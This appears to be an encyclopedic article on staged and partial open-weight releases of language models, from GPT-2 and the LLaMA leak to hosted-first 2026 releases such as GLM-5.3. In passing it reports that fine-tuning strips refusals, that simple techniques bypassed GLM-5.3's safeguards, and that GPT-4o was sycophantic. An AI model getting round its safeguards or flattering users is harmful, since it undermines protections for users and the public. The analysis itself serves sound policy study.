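# Staged and partial open-weight releases of large language models, including sparse mixture-of-experts designs

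## What it means to release a model's weights

A language model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and only let people use the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Many arrangements lie between the two. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, ending with the public download. In a partial release, the developer publishes a model but permanently withholds a component, a capability, a right or part of the network.

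### Weights, training and hosting

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, often words or parts of words. Given a series of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Most of that computation is multiplication by stored numbers called weights, or parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, reports that the larger of the two models has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and 116.8 billion weights, stored in a file of about 65 gigabytes. The program that runs a model is small by comparison and often public, so the weights file is what a developer releases or withholds.

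Developers set the weights in two phases. The first and largest training run, which for gpt-oss covered trillions of tokens of text, produces a base model that can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The second phase, post-training, shapes the model's skills and behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts post-training the models in ChatGPT by training the base model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually also teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training.

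Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, by its developer or anyone else who has the weights. It takes far less data and computing power than the original training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions uses such as adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse certain requests.

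Running a large model takes a lot of memory. Quantization reduces the amount by storing each weight with fewer bits, though this sometimes reduces quality. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At its original 16 bits per weight, the model needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory and eleven Nvidia H100 processors. At 8 bits it needs 405 gigabytes and eight processors, which cost about $200,000 without servers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only a small share of the weights for each token. OpenAI stored most of its weights at 4.25 bits so that the model fits on one 80-gigabyte processor; at 16 bits it would fill about 234 gigabytes. Because large models can require so much hardware, *Beyond Release* distinguishes release from access, since a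 model can be free to download even when most of the people who might want it lack the hardware to run it.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use hosted access, in which the model runs on someone else's servers and they reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. Once weights are public, cloud companies other than the developer can also host the model.

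### Open-weight and open-source

The term "open source" has an older and stricter meaning than its common use for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires software publishers to supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. When work began on a separate definition for AI, nobody had a clear answer to what that form would be for an AI system, according to the questions and answers on the Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

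The definition that came out of that work grants everyone four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish every dataset, since some data cannot lawfully be shared, but must still describe the unshareable data and say where it came from. The same requirements apply to weights released on their own, so a file of weights without the code and data information does not qualify as "Open Source weights", however permissive its licence.

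Few well-known models meet the open-source AI definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe. (Mozilla prints the ten points of the older software definition beside this finding, but the data requirement comes from the AI definition.) The models that do meet the definition tend to come from research groups. A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open-source practice in organisations, listed Pythia, OLMo and Amber as examples of open-source AI and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build OLMo, places Nvidia's Nemotron models between the two groups because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all of it.

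With only a model's weights, a researcher can run the model, adapt it and probe it for faults, but tracing a fault to its origin is harder. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that studying how a model amplifies bias requires comparing its outputs with its training data. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a high test score reflects ability if the test questions might have been in that data.

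### From fully closed to fully open

The usual map of the options comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which sorts releases into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example in Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, beyond reading an announcement if there is one | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More over time, as the developer widens access | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
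| Hosted | Type requests into an app or website | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Hold, run and alter the weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain every component, including data and code | BLOOM |

The second row, staged release, fits the scheme awkwardly because it describes a way of moving between levels of access, while the other five rows describe what outsiders have at a given moment. Solaiman classifies each system by the release method its developer first announced, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it. A later seven-level list by Bengio and colleagues treats staging as a strategy rather than a level. It also places BLOOM one step short of fully open because the model's licence restricts some uses.

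For example, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made its model Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November, Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This plan would move the model from the fourth row of the gradient to the fifth, with a planned holding period (the time between first availability and the public release of the weights) of twelve days.

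Partial releases are harder to rank on a single scale of openness, because developers can hold back different kinds of things. Kapoor and colleagues offer a more useful breakdown, based on which assets a developer shares, with whom and for what purposes. They add that the answers may change over time. A developer can limit the assets by withholding training code, the people by giving selected partners access before the public (early access), and the purposes by forbidding some commercial uses in the licence. A staged release changes one or more of these limits on a schedule. Strictly speaking, almost every open-weight model is a partial release, since almost none comes with its training data.

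### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

The largest step on the gradient is from API to download, because the developer gives up control of the model. A company that hosts a model can see the requests sent to it, check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close the accounts of people who break its rules. It can also filter out dangerous requests or answers. If the model proves faulty, the company can change it for everyone at once or take it offline.

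OpenAI used the last of these powers in April 2025. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places ahead of each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

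*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this episode with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and OpenAI could not recall those copies. OpenAI had warned in the model card that once the models were out, determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. Nobody had found a fault in gpt-oss that required a recall, so the contrast is about what OpenAI could have done, not which model caused more harm.

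A developer that releases a model's weights keeps a little influence over how the model is used. It can post a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers but not to motivated ones, who can find copies elsewhere. Companies that host the model for others can monitor their own customers, and the developer may be able to arrange this with them. None of these measures affects someone who runs the model on private hardware, who can also switch off any external filter that came with the download.

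Users find ways past the safeguards of hosted models too, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would escape the host's controls, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The permanence of a release is also partly a benefit. A hospital that runs a downloaded model keeps its patients' data in-house and knows that the model will be the same next year. Users of a hosted model have no such assurance, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies retire closed models so regularly that researchers can no longer reproduce published results.

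### Marginal risk and the order of steps

Whether a loss of control matters depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by this measure, comparing them with closed models and older technology such as web search. If a model gives a would-be attacker only what a search engine already supplies, its marginal risk is low, even if its output looks alarming. In early 2024, they surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly made this comparison.

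To assess the risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a private copy to strengthen its dangerous biological skills and compared it with open models that others had already published. On most of the tests, at least one of those models, unmodified, came close to matching the altered copy. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

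When developers judge a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists, each release permanently becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Bengio and colleagues warn that releases which each look acceptable can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. As a hypothetical example, if ten successive releases each raised some risk by 3 per cent, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the risk would end up 34 per cent higher.

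Irreversibility also explains why the order of steps matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which itself publishes leading open-weight models. A developer that starts with hosted access can still stop if something goes wrong. If it publishes the weights first, it may learn the same things from users when it can no longer withdraw the model. The framework therefore recommends that a developer set lower warning thresholds when testing a model it intends to publish, since no host's safeguards will be there to limit the harm from a mistake.

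The GPT-4o sycophancy episode gives some support to starting with a hosted service. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, and the sycophancy became obvious only after wide use. However, sycophancy is a fault that ordinary users encounter. A developer learns much less from a hosted service about what a skilled person could do by fine-tuning the weights, since nobody outside the company has them yet.

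### Who publishes leading open weights in late 2026

The major publishers of open-weight models are mostly Chinese companies. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, every entry after gpt-oss in August 2025 comes from Moonshot or Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek are the other major Chinese publishers. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the preceding year. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and according to Mozilla, Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

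American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, also publish weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026.

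## Staging by model size and by application, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 one size at a time in 2019, starting with the smallest. Meta later made people apply for access to its strongest models, OPT-175B in 2022 and LLaMA in 2023. Neither method restricted access for long, because two students published their own version of the largest GPT-2 before OpenAI released it, and LLaMA leaked within about a week of its release.

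### GPT-2, from smallest to largest

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could write a page or more of coherent text, though it often needed a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that the model could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the weights of the other three, the training data and the training code.

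Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected the risk of misuse to rise with size. It released the smallest version first so that it could see how people used each one before deciding on the next. OpenAI could not take back a version after releasing it, but each one was weaker than the versions still withheld.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
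|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest one but much less than the largest, and that many other groups could already train something similar. It also began sharing the two unreleased sizes with outside researchers. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on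 detecting the model's text after the model had been fine-tuned.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises OpenAI's terms for partners. Partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

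These terms let the developer decide who could examine its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Otherwise, auditors might fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research on credibility. In an early experiment, a person picked out the better GPT-2 articles before readers saw them. In one group of readers, 72 per cent found these articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. In its post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

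Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. They took the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had each of the three larger models continue it 300 times. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Readers often explained errors away, though one objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story.

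OpenAI said the small gain in credibility score from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made it more inclined to release the largest model. This was an early marginal-risk argument, but it compared the model with one that OpenAI itself had published three months before. The experiment also covered only one news story, and a credibility score is a weak measure of how useful a spammer would find the model.

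The detection results were less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the largest model. The company had estimated in August that a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate in real use, because people write most text online. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, for example, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine text would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 human-written posts, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

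Fine-tuning made detection harder still. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements and got fairly consistent propaganda from each. Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of it. But Grover almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated, so the researchers concluded that an expert would have good reason to suspect an account if Grover flagged even one or two per cent of its posts.

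OpenAI also looked for misuse on public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code and no actual cases. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and most participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method could not reveal what skilled criminals or governments were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The nine months therefore produced decent evidence about misuse by amateurs but very little about the people most able to do harm.

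### The students who got there first

In August 2019, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of the model. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They released the weights and the data.

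The students argued that delaying a release protects the public only if the model is hard to copy, and that defenders needed models like this one to detect machine-written text. They tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team and failed. OpenAI wrote that it was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their replications, though by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

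OpenAI's partners had access to the largest model from May, about six months before its public release in November. The Brown replica appeared roughly halfway through that period. Withholding weights stops protecting anyone once another group publishes an equivalent model, so OpenAI also depended on the restraint of people like Leahy.

How long a developer can usefully delay a release depends largely on what it costs to copy the model, and that cost can fall quickly. By May 2024, a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The replication of GPT-2 in August 2019 limited what OpenAI could gain by waiting longer, though researchers had already made use of the delay to build detectors and study the model's output.

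### The argument over GPT-2

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI's secrecy over GPT-2 was a sensible precaution or a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The day after the announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many saw GPT-2 as just a bigger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, and the secrecy as a way to get attention.

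Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, took the risk more seriously. He compared a sudden release to publishing a software flaw before anyone has had time to fix it. He estimated that another group could train an equivalent model for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, which was close to the cost the Brown students later reported. He thought this would take at least a couple of months. But he also saw that withholding the model would delay the wrong people, because a government running a disinformation campaign could easily spend $100,000, while small organisations, including many that might help defend against such a campaign, could not. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

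The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI. It rejected the comparison between OpenAI's language model and Photoshop, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI had conceded some of this in advance. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It aimed to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It also published about 250,000 sample texts from each version of the model so that researchers without the weights could study its output. Grover's developers argued that releasing large models helps defenders. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits but replied that it also enables misuse and that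 no defence is impenetrable.

By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, saying it wanted to give others a full test case.

The public evidence favors the critics who thought the threat was small. A full-size replica had been available since August, and by November OpenAI had no strong evidence of misuse. But that was only three months, and OpenAI's monitoring would have missed the most capable users. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later had doubts too. Willison (2024) quotes him on how hard it is to predict such harms and on the danger of using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

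### OPT-175B and access by application

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of Meta models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The largest roughly matched GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API. When Meta released the models in May 2022, anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for OPT-175B. Applicants could come from universities, government, civil society or industry laboratories, and the licence barred commercial use. Meta also excluded military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data, according to *GPT-Free*, a news item on the release.

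Meta's researchers wanted others to be able to examine a large model directly, which is not possible through an API, and to save them the cost and carbon emissions of training another one. They also considered the technology premature for commercial use. In their tests, OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text. Meta vetted the model's users, but the model itself had almost no safeguards. The researchers had added no protections against toxic text because they wanted a faithful replica of GPT-3.

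By 26 July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests for access and granted it to 668 organisations and individuals in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. That was at most 15 per cent of the requests after twelve weeks, although Meta was admitting people gradually and had not necessarily refused the rest. Staff checked each form by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an email address from a university or industry laboratory, and a detailed research plan. An independent researcher without these would have had to wait, much as Howard had feared with GPT-2.

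### LLaMA and the leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. This time researchers had to apply for access to every size, and Meta decided case by case. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it had chosen a non-commercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

On 3 March, someone posted a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The copy was a torrent, which means downloaders passed pieces of the file to one another and there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that someone also asked Meta, on the company's public code page, to add a link to the torrent. Meta sent takedown requests, and the code-sharing site GitHub took at least one copy offline. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s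 Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness.

LLaMA was also much easier to run than OPT-175B. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger. At 16 bits per weight, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 gigabytes, compared with about 350 for a 175-billion-parameter model.

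A single leak can defeat an approval process, because each successful applicant receives a complete copy of the model. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Meta had approved 668 recipients for OPT-175B by July 2022. With that many recipients, the chance of a leak is 49 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent, and above 99 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent. Real recipients are neither identical nor independent, but each new approval adds to the risk, and careful vetting of the others cannot make up for one leak. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that sharing a model with more partners makes a premature release more likely.

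After the leak, Meta could enforce its licence only against people it could identify, but the licence still restricted those who were willing to follow it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, gives the example of a Stanford team that fine-tuned LLaMA to make a model called Alpaca. The team withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, even though anyone could download the leaked LLaMA weights.

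The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked, as LLaMA's did. Solaiman notes that the leak came in 2022, twelve days after the developer opened a hosted version and before the planned release.

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask about the leak. They said that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office. Open-source advocates told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open development. Meta became more open in July, when it released LLaMA's successor for both research and commercial use. *Llama 2* (2023) argued that openness would make the models better and safer.

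### What is left of these methods in 2026

Developers have largely stopped vetting people before letting them download leading open-weight models. The licences Lambert surveyed in October 2026 either allow almost any use or add conditions on revenue, branding or acceptable use, and none restricts a model to approved researchers. Developers still publish families of models in several sizes, but they no longer need to release the smallest first. OpenAI, for example, released both sizes of gpt-oss together.

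Developers still use other parts of the GPT-2 release, such as giving some partners early access, publishing model cards and comparing a new model's risks with those of existing ones. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also includes staged release among the controls that developers should consider. The main change is in what the public gets first. In 2019 it was a smaller model to download, whereas Moonshot began with hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. The wait is also shorter, at twelve days in Moonshot's plan compared with nine months for GPT-2.

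## Offering a hosted service first and the weights later

In 2026, developers mainly stage open-weight releases by opening a hosted service and publishing the weights days or weeks later. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3 in August, saying the model had become better at hacking than the company expected and needed more safety work. Moonshot had waited eleven days with Kimi K3 in July. Waiting gives the developer time to test the model, but it also brings in revenue and publicity, so the schedule alone is poor evidence of why a developer waited.

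### From launch to download

The developer first announces the model, usually with test scores and a release date for the weights. It opens the hosted service at about the same time, through an app, a subscription or an API. Customers can use the full model immediately, but the developer, as its host, keeps control of it until the weights can be downloaded.

While the hosted service runs, the developer tests the model and hardens it by adding or strengthening safeguards. Filters and monitoring systems on the host's servers protect only the hosted service. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, so casual users who download the model and never fine-tune it will still encounter the refusals. Testing can also help without any hardening if a bad result leads the developer to postpone or cancel the release of the weights.

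Finally, the developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, with a licence, a model card and instructions for running the model. Other people start copying and altering the model within days. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, reports 94,403 downloads of that model by 2 September, days after its release. Outside developers had already made several quantized versions, and one set of these had 74,544 downloads.

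The gap between the hosted service and the download can be very short. *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (The Context, 2026) reports that on 14 June, subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use GLM-5.2, but the weights were not yet on Hugging Face. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, from the US standards agency NIST, dates the open-weight release to 16 June.

### The launch of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training.

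Z.ai deliberately developed the model's skill at finding security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, suggests that the model also improved more than expected at exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's scores fit this interpretation.

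| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench | Work towards attacks on a browser component | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour budget | Develop attacks, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 | 36 |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour budget | Develop attacks, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 70 |

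Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks asks the model to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (18 August 2026), although press reports described it as a test of finding flaws. ExploitBench uses 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for up to 16 steps towards a full attack, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 per cent does not mean that it completed attacks on half of the bugs. Z.ai adjusted the hours in ExploitGym for how fast each model produces text, so they are not clock hours.

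On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 still scored well below the best closed models, from Anthropic (78.0 per cent) and OpenAI (76.5 per cent). The marginal risk of publishing its weights depends more on how it compares with models people could already download. GLM-5.3 was a little better than Kimi K3 at triggering known flaws and much better at exploiting them.

In its launch post, quoted by the website traeai, Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks". The company said it would first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen of Reuters (2026) reported that the public release would follow in about two weeks, after Z.ai completed its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme that would admit more partners over time.

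Z.ai sold ordinary customers access to GLM-5.3 while its partners examined the model and before the weights came out, although Axios described access as limited to those partners. Four days after the launch, noze described the API as the way to use the model. The Batch listed subscriptions from $18 to $168 a month and API prices of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

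Z.ai also argued for publishing the weights. Anthropic let only vetted organisations use Mythos 5, a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, but Z.ai thought that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. It announced Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected projects and give defenders access to its models.

A recent incident supported this argument. Hugging Face said in July that it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, after the safeguards on leading American models kept them from helping. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more worried about attackers, and warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

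### The ledger of flaws

Z.ai launched a public ledger of security flaws on the same day as the model. On 18 August, the ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, with 1,097 of them rated critical or high. Z.ai had disclosed only 53. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finders keep the details secret while maintainers prepare a fix.

Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found the flaws. noze checked who had submitted them and found that most came from outside groups. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364, or 56 per cent, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. These groups may have used GLM models, but the total is better evidence of a large disclosure programme than of what GLM-5.3 could do alone.

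### What Z.ai reported about the two weeks

*GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, dates the release of the weights to 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. noze gives 25 August, but Z.ai kept its promise whichever date is correct.

It is much harder to tell what the company did with the time. At launch, Z.ai said it was already screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training remains with the model when the weights are released. Through its trusted-access programme, Z.ai can decide who uses sensitive functions on its own servers, but it admitted, according to Axios, that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

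Z.ai had promised more testing and stronger safeguards during the wait, but it reported neither in the *GLM-5.3* model card. The card has no safety section, no findings from the security partners and no list of changes since 14 August. The scores for CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are the ones Z.ai announced at launch. Z.ai may have left the model's hacking skills as they were, or changed the weights without repeating the tests. Extra training in refusing harmful requests might not affect these scores.

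In a Hugging Face discussion, at least one user called the published GLM-5.3 fantastic but complained that it refused more requests than GLM-5.2, in the same language as Anthropic's Claude. This is one person's impression, and because it compares the model with its predecessor, it cannot show whether Z.ai added the refusals before or after 14 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

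The two-week delay was a real change from how Z.ai handled GLM-5.2, but nothing in the model card shows that it made the weights safer. Z.ai may have good reason to keep its partners' detailed findings private, since they could help attackers, but it could still have published how often the model refused harmful requests before and after the safety work.

### Other models on a similar schedule

Several other developers and models followed the same order in 2026, with or without a safety reason.

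| Model | First available to outsiders | Weights public | Holding period | Stated reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | By 14 June | 16 June | About 2 days | Hosted first for subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | Date announced in advance; no reason on the countdown page |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | Safety tests and stronger safeguards |
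| GLM-5.3-Flash | Before 26 August, as "Ox Alpha" | 26 August | The length of the anonymous trial | No wait after the announcement |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October, as a preview | Promised for late October | About 3 weeks, as planned | Weights to follow the preview |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days | Date promised at launch |

The delay before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights was about twelve days longer than for GLM-5.2. This supports Z.ai's account, because the company had recently shown that it could publish weights almost at once. But the delay was only three days longer than Kimi K3's and two days longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so a delay of about two weeks is not in itself a sign of unusual caution.

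Delaying the weights can also serve safety when the developer gives no safety reason for the delay. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the model's weights were released. Moonshot addressed part of the hacking risk from Kimi K3.1 Pro before launch by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data.

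Z.ai handled GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 321 billion parameters, differently from the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3. Flash also has a new base model and can process images and video, according to IntuitionLabs, which dates its release to 26 August. Before then, people had been using it on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it. When Z.ai revealed the model's real name, it also published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

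Flash's weights were released when it was announced, but outsiders could use the hosted model before then. An anonymous trial lets a developer see how people respond to a model without its maker's reputation influencing them, and it also makes people curious. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads, nearly five times as many as GLM-5.3.

### Commercial and practical reasons to wait

Until a developer publishes the weights, it decides who can sell access to the model and at what price. Publication brings in competitors, but the developer can still sell access. In an interview for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said Moonshot could keep selling subscriptions and API access to Kimi K3 after other companies began to host it.

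Two extra weeks as the only seller may be worth little to Z.ai if it loses money on much of its hosted use. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who described the company as being on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing" and expected the cost of running its models to increase its losses.

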